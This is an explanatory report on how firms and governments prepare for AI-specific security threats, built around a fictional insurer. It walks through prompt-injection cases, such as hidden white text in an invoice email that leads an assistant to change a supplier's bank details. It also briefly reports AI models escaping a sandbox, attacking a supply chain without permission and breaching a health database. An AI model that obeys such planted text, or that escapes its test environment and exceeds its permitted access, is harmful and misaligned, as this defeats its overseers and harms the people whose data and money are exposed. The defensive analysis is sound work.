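# Organisational Preparedness for AI-Specific Security Threats Across Countries and Firms

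## What counts as an AI-specific security threat, and what does it mean to be prepared?

Organisational preparedness for AI-specific security threats is the ability of a company, public agency or other body to prevent, detect, contain and recover from attacks on AI systems or their data, and from attacks that AI makes possible or much cheaper. It lies between ordinary cybersecurity, which protects computers and networks from intruders, and the protection of machine-learning models, which can fail in ways that other software cannot. It matters more now that organisations connect large language models (LLMs, the text-generating models behind chatbots) to their own documents, email and databases. Governments publish strategies and guidance on preparedness, vendors run surveys, and researchers rank countries and companies.

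People in the field do not agree on what "AI security" covers. *CISOがおさえておきたいAIセキュリティの基本* (JNSA, 2026) describes how a working group of this Japanese network-security association got little out of discussing AI security for chief information security officers, because its members had no settled model of the subject. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term very broadly, to cover protecting models, strengthening cyber defence with AI, and containing AI systems that might turn malicious. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) confines it to protecting AI systems and keeping them accountable.

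### The parts of an AI system that an attacker can reach

Aldermoor, an invented insurer, uses an AI assistant on its claims desk. It rents the model from a developer (the organisation that builds a model), so Aldermoor is the deployer (the organisation that puts it to use). When a customer types a question, a filter checks the text and passes it to a coordinating program. That program adds Aldermoor's standing instructions, looks up the customer's file and any relevant documents, and sends everything to the model. A second filter checks the answer before it reaches the customer. *AI セキュリティ分科会取りまとめ* (2025), the findings of an expert panel on AI security at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, treats much the same layout as typical.

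An attacker can target the model, the data it learned from, the prompts (both customers' questions and Aldermoor's standing instructions), the tools and databases the assistant can operate, or the suppliers behind all of these. The model is made up of learned numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model.

Prompt injection is text placed in an AI system's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives its owner's orders and everyone else's text in the same form. In direct injection, the attacker types the text in. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves it in a web page, email or file that the model will read later. Indirect injection should worry Aldermoor more, because anybody who can attach a document to a claim can try it. The Japanese government's IT promotion agency, IPA, publishes an annual list of the ten leading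 threats to organisations. Its 2026 edition, *情報セキュリティ 10 大脅威 2026 解説書［組織編］*, describes a real case, EchoLeak, in which invisible text in an email could make Microsoft's office assistant send confidential data out of the company without the user doing anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by tampering with the data it learns from or retrieves. The ministry's panel counts only tampering with training data, and classifies a doctored document that the model retrieves as indirect prompt injection. Two firms that log the same doctored document under these two definitions will report different data poisoning totals.

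Evasion means altering an input so that a model misjudges it, as when a fraudster retouches a photograph of a dented car until Aldermoor's fraud detector accepts it. Gekker and colleagues note that early work on AI security focused mainly on fooling classifiers in this way. In model inversion, the attacker queries a model many times and uses the answers to infer details about the people whose records the model was trained on.

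Weight theft is copying a model's weights from the developer or from whoever hosts them. Gekker and colleagues estimate that billions of dollars of research investment went into such weights, and they expect foreign intelligence services to try to steal them. Aldermoor holds no weights, so its supplier faces this threat. An attacker who cannot get the weights may still imitate the model by querying it many times and analysing the probabilities it gives to each word. The ministry's panel calls this model extraction and suggests withholding those probabilities and limiting how many requests a user can make.

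The panel ranks these threats by how much an attacker needs beforehand. Prompt injection and denial of service, in which heavy requests stall the system or run up a large bill, rank highest because they take little more than the ability to send requests. Poisoning, model tampering and extraction require a foothold in the supply of data or models, or prolonged access. The panel also reports that Japan's National Institute of Informatics ran an online game in which players attacked a language model, and 8,911 of about 58,000 attempts succeeded. That rate, roughly 15%, does not carry over to a defended company system, but it fits the panel's warning that no single control (a specific technical or procedural safeguard) removes the problem and that defenders need several at once.

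*Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, offers a workable rule for identifying AI vulnerabilities. A vulnerability counts as one if it exists only because machine learning is present, and as a software vulnerability if it would persist without any AI. Prompt injection is therefore an AI vulnerability, while a missing login check on the server that runs an AI assistant is a software vulnerability, though exploiting either can give an intruder the same access.

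### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

Japan's cabinet adopted a five-year cybersecurity strategy on 23 December 2025, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Adopts New Cybersecurity Strategy* (2025). IPA credits that strategy with officially dividing the field into securing AI itself, using AI for security, and countering cyberattacks that abuse AI. The agency's news bulletin used only these three headings in *AI セキュリティ短信 2026 年 3 月号* (2026), but had added a fourth, AI safety, by *AI セキュリティ短信 2026 年 8 月号* (2026).

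The division is useful because the defender's work differs under each heading. Securing AI means knowing which AI systems the organisation runs, limiting what they can access and checking where models and data came from. An organisation with no AI has none of this to do. Every organisation, however, has to counter attacks that abuse AI. IPA's August bulletin describes a test in which the developer Anthropic gave its model little more than the published fixes for 18 flaws in the Firefox browser. The model built demonstration attacks for 14 of them and turned eight into working break-ins in about 12 hours. Aldermoor's exposure to such attacks depends on how fast it updates its browsers, and would be the same if it had never bought an AI assistant. Using AI for security is a means of defence, not a threat. For example, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026)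 commits the government to using the most capable models to search its own critical systems for vulnerabilities.

Some incidents fit more than one category. The August bulletin includes a report by Sysdig, a security company, of a ransomware attack that a language model ran from start to finish. Sysdig inferred the AI's role from the attacker's behaviour, including code that included explanations of what it did and a correct fix 31 seconds after a failed login. The attacker got in through a missing login check on an internet-facing copy of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. So the attacker used AI and entered through an AI system, but by the British rule the weakness was an ordinary software one. IPA files the case under attacks that abuse AI. It also files similar cases differently, putting a flaw shared by six AI coding assistants under securing AI and a comparable flaw in ten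 of eleven open-source coding agents under attacks that abuse AI. Whoever records incidents would do better to note separately whether the attacker used AI and whether an AI system was the target, since both can be true.

Surveys and rankings often do not define AI-specific threats or preparedness. IPA's 2026 list of threats ranked "cyber risks surrounding the use of AI" third. That entry covers staff pasting secrets into unapproved chatbots, false statements by chatbots, criminals' use of AI and flaws in AI products. IPA cautions that the order reflects its selection committee's vote on social impact and does not measure danger.

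A survey that asks a single question about readiness for "AI threats" cannot show whether firms are less prepared for attacks made with AI or for attacks on their own AI, however large the sample. Suppose 60% of firms are ready for the first kind and 20% for the second. If every respondent takes the question to mean both kinds, between 0 and 20% will say yes, depending on how many firms are ready for both. If every respondent takes it to mean either kind, between 60 and 80% will say yes. Real respondents will divide between the two readings, so the published figure could be almost anywhere from 0 to 80%. All these ranges would be the same if 20% of firms were ready for attacks made with AI and 60% for attacks on their own AI.

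Asking about each kind of threat separately solves this, provided readers keep the answers apart. IPA's August bulletin summarises a survey of 1,138 decision-makers, backed by the security company Outtake, in which 47% had confirmed or suspected faked voices or video of their executives or brands, and 4% had full sight and control of their AI agents' dealings with the outside. (An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions with limited human involvement.) Each of these figures can be interpreted, but the 7% who called their whole programme advanced cannot be taken as a measure of preparedness for either threat. Gekker and colleagues run into a similar difficulty when they quote World Economic Forum figures from 2025 as evidence of a widening gap: 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly, and 37% had a process for checking the security of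 AI tools before use. The first figure could reflect attackers' AI, defenders' AI or both, and the second concerns one control on a firm's own tools, so the difference between them does not measure a gap in preparedness.

### Preparedness and the things people mistake for it

Preventing, detecting, containing and recovering from an attack are separate parts of preparedness. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which IPA describes in the August bulletin, restricts features that communicate with outside systems. OpenAI acknowledges that malicious instructions can still get in through a stored web page or an uploaded file. The setting is a form of containment because it targets the last step of the attack, when data leaves, and a count of attacks blocked at entry would not include it. In the Langflow case, the attacker's program neither stored nor sent the key needed to unlock the victim's files,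 so paying would not have restored them, and recovery depended on what the victim had saved elsewhere.

Preparedness also depends on whether controls hold. In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told executives that they should be confident their controls will keep working during a real incident. The next month, an isolation control failed at OpenAI, which was testing a model with loosened safeguards in an environment whose only outward link was a relay server. The model exploited an unknown flaw in the relay, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

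Maturity describes how systematic an organisation's security practices are, usually rated on a scale of levels. A mature firm follows its practices consistently and can show that it does. This makes good protection more likely, but a firm can follow a thorough routine that leaves out the system an attacker targets.

Legal compliance is narrower still. Japanese law protects a trade secret only if its owner has managed it as a secret. The ministry's panel reasons that a firm using an AI system with the recommended controls would still meet that condition even if the system leaked the data. Aldermoor could then have a decent case in court even though a competitor had its pricing formula. The panel also left AI agents out of its guidance because the threats to them were still changing too fast to define, so a firm could follow all of the guidance and have no controls for its agents.

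Resilience is the capacity to keep working and recover when an attack gets through. A notice to infrastructure operators from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare stresses the ability to keep providing the service after cutting outside connections, and to restore compromised systems quickly while still disconnected, with plans and drills for both. These abilities help whatever tool the attacker used. They do little about theft, because copying model weights or claims files doesn't interrupt any service and a recovery plan can't retrieve the copies.

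Finally, confidence is what managers believe about their company's preparedness. Chang and colleagues, who work for Cisco, a seller of security products, report that 29% of companies call themselves fully equipped against AI threats. That figure measures belief, and managers can sincerely believe they are prepared and be wrong. The British department's assessment included interviews with five client organisations in insurance, banking and media, some of which did not know that their own operations used AI.

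### Four kinds of measure

Published claims about preparedness rest on four kinds of evidence. Here is how Aldermoor might fare on each, with invented results.

| Measure | What the judge has to go on | Aldermoor's result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire answers | The security chief's own replies, unchecked | Yes to 8 questions out of 10 |
| Assessment against levels, with evidence | Documents, logs and interviews that an assessor examines | Level 2 of 5 |
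| Scoring of public documents | Whatever the firm has chosen to publish | 9 points out of 12, the best in its sector |
| Performance in a test or exercise | What happens when testers attack the system or staff rehearse an incident | Customer data leaked in 3 attempts out of 20; staff noticed after two days; service restored in four hours |

When asked about AI threats, the security chief honestly said yes, thinking of cloned voices and well-written phishing, on which Aldermoor has done real work. The assessor asked for evidence and gave Aldermoor a low level. It had an AI policy and a list of its AI systems, but no record that anyone had reviewed the model's supplier or rechecked the assistant's permissions after launch. The people who scored public documents did not see those gaps, and gave points for a long policy on responsible AI and a named executive in charge.

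Then a red team, authorised by Aldermoor to attack the system and find its weaknesses, hid instructions in a claim attachment. In three of twenty attempts, the assistant emailed another customer's record to an outside address. Staff did not notice the alert until two days later. In a separate drill, they shut the assistant down and had the claims desk running without it in four hours. On these results alone, Aldermoor is poor at preventing and detecting attacks but rather good at recovering from them, a difference that a single pass-or-fail grade would have hidden.

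Tests have their own limits. Three leaks in twenty attempts is a rate of 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Even with no leaks in twenty attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in seven. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt is independent and has a 15% chance of success, ten attempts will succeed at least once about 80% of the time. Test conditions matter as much as the number of attempts. IPA's August bulletin describes 122 runs in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions. The institute had deliberately switched internet access on and safety classifiers off, and it warned that normal use is different.

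The four measures also change at different rates. Suppose Aldermoor's engineers spend an afternoon removing the assistant's right to send email outside the company. When the red team returns, the hidden instructions still get through, but nothing leaves the company. The security chief's answers still score 8 out of 10, the public documents still score 9 out of 12, and the assessor is not due until next year. A rival insurer that had restricted its assistant this way from the start but published nothing would have ranked last in the sector on documents, yet ahead of Aldermoor in the first red-team test.

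## How do governments organise defences for AI systems?

Governments mostly organise defences for AI systems by expanding the work of agencies that already dealt with computer intrusions, and by adding an AI institute that tests models. These bodies do work that a single firm cannot do alone. Aldermoor, the fictional insurer, can remove its assistant's permission to send email within an afternoon, but it cannot examine a new model before criminals get access to it. It also won't learn that an attacker used the same trick on a hospital a week earlier unless someone tells it.

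### Six jobs and the bodies that do them

Governments test models, issue warnings, receive incident reports, run exercises and direct critical infrastructure such as power, water, health and banking. Recently, they have also begun to restrict who may use dangerous models.

Testing here means giving a model a hacking task in a closed environment and recording how far it gets. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023, says it had studied more than 30 advanced systems within about two years. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets access to models before release through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had followed by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The EU assigns testing to the European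 Commission's AI Office, which can demand access to general-purpose models. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, requires a security assessment, which also covers forbidden content, before a public chatbot launches.

Testing AI systems can itself be dangerous. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and tightened the security of its test environment. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a software supply chain without permission.

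Government agencies collect traces of attacks and warn likely victims. The UK government's technical authority on cyber security, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), runs a service called Early Warning. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the service told 8,500 organisations of suspected break-ins in the year to August 2026. In India, the national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, does this work. CERT-In and its Singaporean counterpart agreed in October 2026 to exchange information and coordinate their responses to incidents, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore.

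Advice on AI agents spreads between governments more easily than the models do. In July 2025 AISI described a joint international test of agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. That October, Singapore published draft guidance on securing agents, asking system owners to map each step of an agent's work and find where an attacker could interfere (Computer Weekly, *Singapore unveils efforts to govern agentic AI, prepare for post-quantum era*, 2025). The NCSC's advice on defending against attackers who use agents largely matches that of American and other agencies.

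The agencies that issue warnings usually receive incident reports too. The NCSC received 1,831 in the year to August, intervened in 337 and classed 80 as nationally significant. These figures show little about AI. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through internet-facing applications, phishing, misused accounts or remote services, and a phishing email is put in the same category whether a person or a model wrote it.

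Governments rehearse their response through exercises. Singapore's largest, Exercise Cyber Star, involved nearly 500 people from its civil cybersecurity agency, the armed forces and 11 critical sectors in 2025. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs a Europe-wide exercise called Cyber Europe.

Countries differ most in how they direct critical infrastructure. Singapore puts operators in all 11 sectors under one Cybersecurity Act and one commissioner. In Japan, each ministry handles its own sector. The health ministry, for example, issued a notice on keeping services running while cut off from outside networks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding orders only to civilian federal agencies, so banks and utilities answer to their own regulators. Britain also divides the work by sector, though a bill now before Parliament would bring new sectors into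 scope and give ministers powers to act, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

Few states have restricted access to a model on security grounds. The US did so in June 2026 through export controls. The EU's AI Office can legally order a general-purpose model off the market, and China's Cyberspace Administration can stop a service within the country. In the other four countries, developers and their home governments largely decide whether to restrict access.

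| | Tests models | Issues warnings | Receives incident reports | Runs exercises | Directs critical infrastructure | Restricts access to dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AISI | NCSC | NCSC, sector regulators | NCSC | Sector regulators | Mostly foreign developers |
| US | CAISI; National Security Agency sets the threshold for special handling | CISA | CISA, FBI | CISA | Sector regulators; CISA for civilian federal agencies | Commerce Department, by export control; White House, by request |
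| EU | AI Office | ENISA, national response teams | National response teams or regulators; AI Office for the most capable models | ENISA | National regulators | AI Office |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | CNCERT (response team) | Cyberspace Administration, police | Ministry of Public Security | Ministry of Public Security, sector regulators | Cyberspace Administration |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Cyber Security Agency | Cyber Security Agency | Cyber Security Agency | Cyber Security Agency | Mostly foreign developers |
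| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | National Cybersecurity Office, JPCERT/CC (response team), IPA | Sector ministries, JPCERT/CC | National Cybersecurity Office | Sector ministries | Mostly foreign developers |
| India (lower-middle income) | IndiaAI Safety Institute | CERT-In | CERT-In | CERT-In | National centre for critical infrastructure protection, sector regulators | Mostly foreign developers |

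India is better equipped than many lower-income countries. It has a large software industry and its own AI institute, while many poorer states have a response team and little else on the list.

### Singapore reviews its defences against a model it cannot test

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said that in internal testing Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in major operating systems and browsers. It released the model to a limited group of partners. Singapore's government had no direct access and knew of no local bank that did.

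The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) issued an advisory that month, then wrote to the boards and senior executives of every owner of critical infrastructure. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, described the letter to parliament on 5 May, according to The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026). In the letter, David Koh, then the agency's chief executive, warned that the assumptions behind operators' existing controls and incident plans might no longer hold. Owners had to check whether their risk assessments accounted for attackers with AI, whether they could see all their internet-facing systems, privileged accounts, cloud services and suppliers, and whether they patched and responded fast enough. They also had to review how they governed their own use of AI. Koh wanted owners to present the findings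 to a board or executive risk committee, with a plan to fix each serious gap or an explicit decision to accept it.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA’s Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* (2026) calls this an open letter and refers to its "recommendations", though the press called it an order. The commissioner holds binding powers under the Cybersecurity Act, and the agency has separately required all these operators to earn a security certificate, the Cyber Trust mark, by the end of 2027. But the letter alone is evidence only that boards received a warning. It would take an assessment or an attack to show whether they acted on it.

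Tan told parliament, "Without direct access, we cannot test the model ourselves." Officials relied instead on published evaluations, threat intelligence, talks with the AI companies, and partners who had access to Mythos. Louis Chua, an opposition MP, asked whether those partnerships had led to any fixes. Tan answered that the government was following a broad trend, not a single model, and added that open-source models could develop sophisticated abilities within months.

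Since then Singapore has expanded its capabilities that do not depend on the model. CSA now regularly scans the internet-facing systems of all critical operators from outside, and government engineers use AI tools to run simulated attacks on about 2,000 state systems, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore shifts cyber strategy after UNC3886 attacks, deploys AI security tools* (2026). The national strategy launched on 13 October commits the state to evaluating the best available models and fitting them to its own tools, instead of building a model for every use.

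That same week, CSA and Google held a tabletop exercise on AI agents, in which policymakers, infrastructure leaders and AI safety experts talked through an imagined incident. Participants examined the risks from autonomous agents, discussed safeguards for whole systems and looked for areas where countries could work together. Such an exercise can expose confusion over who has the authority to switch an agent off, but it can't test whether the shutdown mechanism works.

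Singapore has stronger evidence of preparedness from a real intrusion. When the state-backed group UNC3886 got into the country's four main telecoms operators, the authorities contained it without disruption to services, and CSA found no evidence that customer data had leaked. But this was an espionage campaign against telecoms networks, so it does not show how the same people would cope with a hijacked AI agent.

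### The United States moves from invitation to export control

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, tells several departments to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. A developer could ask the government whether a new model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and officials would choose together. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

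Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) states that an earlier draft of the order reportedly set the access period at 90 days, and that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. On the day of the signing, Anthropic widened access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200.

Ten days later, on 12 June and well before the scheme was due, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive did not detail the security concern, but Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round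 a model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and argued that it revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but objected that this government had acted without a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank hostile to the administration, also grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The dispute is over procedure, and Anthropic's account of the evidence comes from only one side of it.

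On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the export controls, stating in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was back online worldwide by the next day.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it publicly as planned, saying the government had requested this. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* describes these partners as government-approved, but OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

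The think tank concludes that the voluntary scheme is now effectively a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view by 26 June. The events fit that reading, but they also fit a narrower one, that officials improvised twice in a month under a new kind of pressure. The scheme's text would help settle the matter, but the administration, which finished it in August, had still not published it by 13 October. On that date, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked, among other things, whether the scheme stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

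### Britain's hardest test falls

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken through Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review the design. The builders planted no weaknesses for the models to find.

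In AISI's hardened cyber range, each model started with a machine attached to the network and no login credentials. It was told only to gain administrative control of the research division's systems, then worked without human guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate under these conditions is unlikely to be below about three in four. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Only in April had a model, Mythos Preview, first finished AISI's earlier, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

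Several conditions made the models' attacks easier. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. One of Windows' built-in defences was off because it clashed with the simulation, and the software lacked the latest fixes. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services that should have required further attacks to reach.

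The lack of an internet connection and human help also held the models back, and AISI thinks a larger budget or better supporting software could improve the results. The simulated company was small and tidy, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks its network may have been more secure than many real ones.

Haigh concluded that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, but he thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. He told organisations to regard any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to take unnecessary systems off the internet, to fix flaws within hours and to rehearse isolation and recovery. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security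 Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that he acknowledged none of this advice is new, though the test now provides measured evidence for acting on it quickly.

### Defences that rest on someone else's decision

Britain could measure the threat because it could test OpenAI's models with the safeguards off, and only the developer of a closed model can supply that version. Singapore had been neither refused nor offered access, so it had to rely on what the British institute and others published about Mythos. An evaluation on a simulated network gives ministers a rough measure of the attacker's strength, but it doesn't show a Singaporean power company which of its own systems the model would get into. Organisations with access could start checking their own systems in April.

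Companies decide who may use these models for defence and who may test them. Anthropic picked the first 50 or so users of Mythos. In August OpenAI offered a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol to defenders it had vetted (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). The June directive showed that a developer's consent may not be enough to secure access. Anthropic had worked with AISI to test Fable's safeguards before launch, but by Anthropic's account the directive's wording would also have covered AISI's foreign staff.

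Governments also depend on AI firms for information about incidents. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health database in June 2026, and the country's prime minister revealed it on 23 September. At the October cyber conference, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon to tell governments about such events in real time. He said this was because the companies learn of incidents first and everyone depends on them (The Straits Times, *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*, 2026). He added that the firms were cooperative but that the matter was "a work in progress". In the US, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, has called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for a mandatory system.

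Ordinary deployers are exposed too. If Aldermoor had run its claims desk on Fable 5, the assistant would have stopped working on the evening of 12 June and stayed down for about 18 days, with no attacker involved. In Aldermoor's drill, staff had the desk running without the assistant in four hours. That preparation would have helped more that month than any control against prompt injection.

This dependence has limits. When a partner with Mythos finds a flaw in a browser and its maker releases a fix, Singapore gets the fix too. However, a model that can turn published fixes into working attacks within hours leaves slow patchers little time. Most of the NCSC's advice can be followed without access to any model. The gap in access also closes over time. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier,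 though it cautioned that the finding may not hold for the latest jumps in ability. Haigh expects open models comparable to the Astra pair during 2027. These would help governments shut out of the closed models, but attackers could download them too.

Singapore hopes to reduce its dependence by building the software that connects models to its defenders' tools, so that it can switch models. CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* quotes Shanmugam describing this as a pragmatic approach. The software protects Singapore if it loses any one supplier, but would help much less if Washington restricted all American models at once, because the alternatives are weaker. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested China's Kimi K3, they found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. China has its own developers, so it is less vulnerable if foreign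 suppliers refuse access, but it must defend itself with weaker models.

### One centre or many sectors

One argument for central organisation is that a single company can see only part of an attack. Darren Teo runs a Singaporean defence ministry agency that hunts state-backed intruders. In The Straits Times' *Sharing ‘weak signals’ early vital as cyber threat actors refine tactics* (2026), he recalls that an operator with a problem used to call only its own IT supplier, while each party held a small piece of the evidence. His agency now collects information on suspicious activity that falls short of an attack, places sensors in critical networks and agrees with firms in advance on how to protect shared data. A central body can spot the same technique in a bank and a port. Having one team test models also makes sense, since few people can do it and a developer is unlikely to open its systems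 to a dozen regulators from each country.

Sector bodies know how much harm a failure in their sector would do. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, gives this as the reason for the country's sectoral rules on AI: a medical diagnosis needs more checking than a delivery route, and greater autonomy calls for stronger assurance. Sector bodies can also build tests that suit their own equipment. The US Department of Energy has a testbed where utilities can attack AI models and compare how easily each one leaks data or misbehaves, which a general hacking test doesn't show. Singapore's media and telecoms regulator has set up a task force of more than 20 experts on AI-enabled attacks against its sector. According to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*, the task force will publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027. That is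 a long wait, given that the institute's hardest test was beaten within a year of its easier one.

A central body seems better for testing models, pooling warnings and bargaining with developers, because the problem is the same for everyone and the skills are scarce. Sector bodies are better placed to decide what an AI agent in a hospital may do, and to rehearse switching it off. Singapore manages to do both because it has only 11 sectors and one city to cover. The US has many small utilities and rural hospitals, and the June order relies on CISA to help such operators get defensive tools and, where appropriate, the covered models.

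Neither arrangement covers everyone. Gwenda Fong, who took over CSA in July, notes that many businesses outside the regulated sectors supply companies within them. A financial regulator may question Aldermoor about its claims assistant, but nobody with comparable powers questions the small firm that wrote the program connecting the assistant to Aldermoor's customer files.

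## How do firms organise defences for the AI systems they use?

Aldermoor has to question its small software suppliers itself, decide what their products may do on its systems, and decide who acts when something goes wrong. Most of this resembles what firms already do for other software, and they usually already employ the people who do it (buyers, system administrators, a security team). Problems arise when none of these people knows that they are responsible for a particular AI system.

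### A hidden instruction reaches the accounts department

In March, Aldermoor's head of accounts buys an email assistant from Pellworth, a software company that is also fictional. At £15 a month per user, it costs too little for the purchasing team to review. The assistant summarises incoming mail, drafts replies and lists the day's tasks. The head of accounts accepts Pellworth's offer to connect it to the supplier database so that it can keep contact details up to date.

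One Monday, a garage that repairs policyholders' cars emails an invoice for £18,400. An intruder who controls the garage's mailbox has added a line of white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant that the garage has changed banks and giving a new account number. The clerk who opens the email sees an ordinary invoice, but the assistant also reads the hidden line, changes the bank details in the database and lists the invoice as ready to pay on Friday. On Wednesday another clerk phones the garage about a different repair, mentions the new bank and learns that the garage hasn't changed banks.

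Criminals have written emails much like this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports an example from Barracuda, an email security company, in which hidden text in an invoice told the AI to add an urgent task changing a supplier's payment details. It is less clear how often such tricks work. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* quotes an engineer at Sublime, another security company, who in May 2026 was seeing a few dozen emails a week with hidden text meant to get them past AI spam filters, but had not seen the technique succeed.

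| Function | Who should have acted at Aldermoor | What the case called for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Head of accounts; IT manager who keeps the list of AI systems | An entry naming the assistant's owner and what it can read and change | Nobody registered it |
| Supplier assessment | Purchasing and security teams | Questions to Pellworth about logs, off switches and warning of flaws | The price fell below the review limit |
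| Access control | Administrator of the supplier database | No right to change bank details | The assistant could edit every field |
| Testing | Red team | Trial emails with hidden instructions | The team tested only the claims assistant |
| Monitoring | Security team | An alert when software changes bank details | The log showed the clerk's name, because the assistant used her login |
| Incident response | On-call security officer, then the legal team | Switch the assistant off, save the logs, tell Pellworth, report | Staff spent two hours finding out who could switch it off |

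Unregistered tools are common even at firms under heavier regulation than an insurer's accounts department. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 32 senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water operators. Staff at 26 of the 27 used AI tools without approval, a practice known as shadow AI, and the other operator had blocked unapproved tools early. Some managers guessed that 80 or 90% of their people did it. The interviewees described people typing into public chatbots, with no sign of AI agents. The study also identifies AI features that appear inside software a firm has already approved. A list that Aldermoor updates only when it buys something will miss these, so the IT manager also needs to check expense claims, login records and suppliers' release notes.

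Even a good supplier assessment would not have revealed an undiscovered flaw in Aldermoor's assistant. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's office assistant, relied on such a flaw. According to Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, researchers reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and the public learned of it in June. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and told customers they had nothing to do. Because the fix had to be made on Microsoft's servers, customers could not have repaired the flaw themselves in the meantime. Aldermoor could therefore usefully ask Pellworth what Aldermoor can do alone, such as which features it can switch off and which logs it will receive, and how soon Pellworth will warn it of a flaw.

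Willison's rule for permissions is to avoid giving any one system the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. An email assistant inherently has the first two, so a firm following the rule has to block the third. Blocking it would not have protected Aldermoor, because the attacker wanted to change a record, not take data out. The rule also has to cover any action that would profit an outsider.

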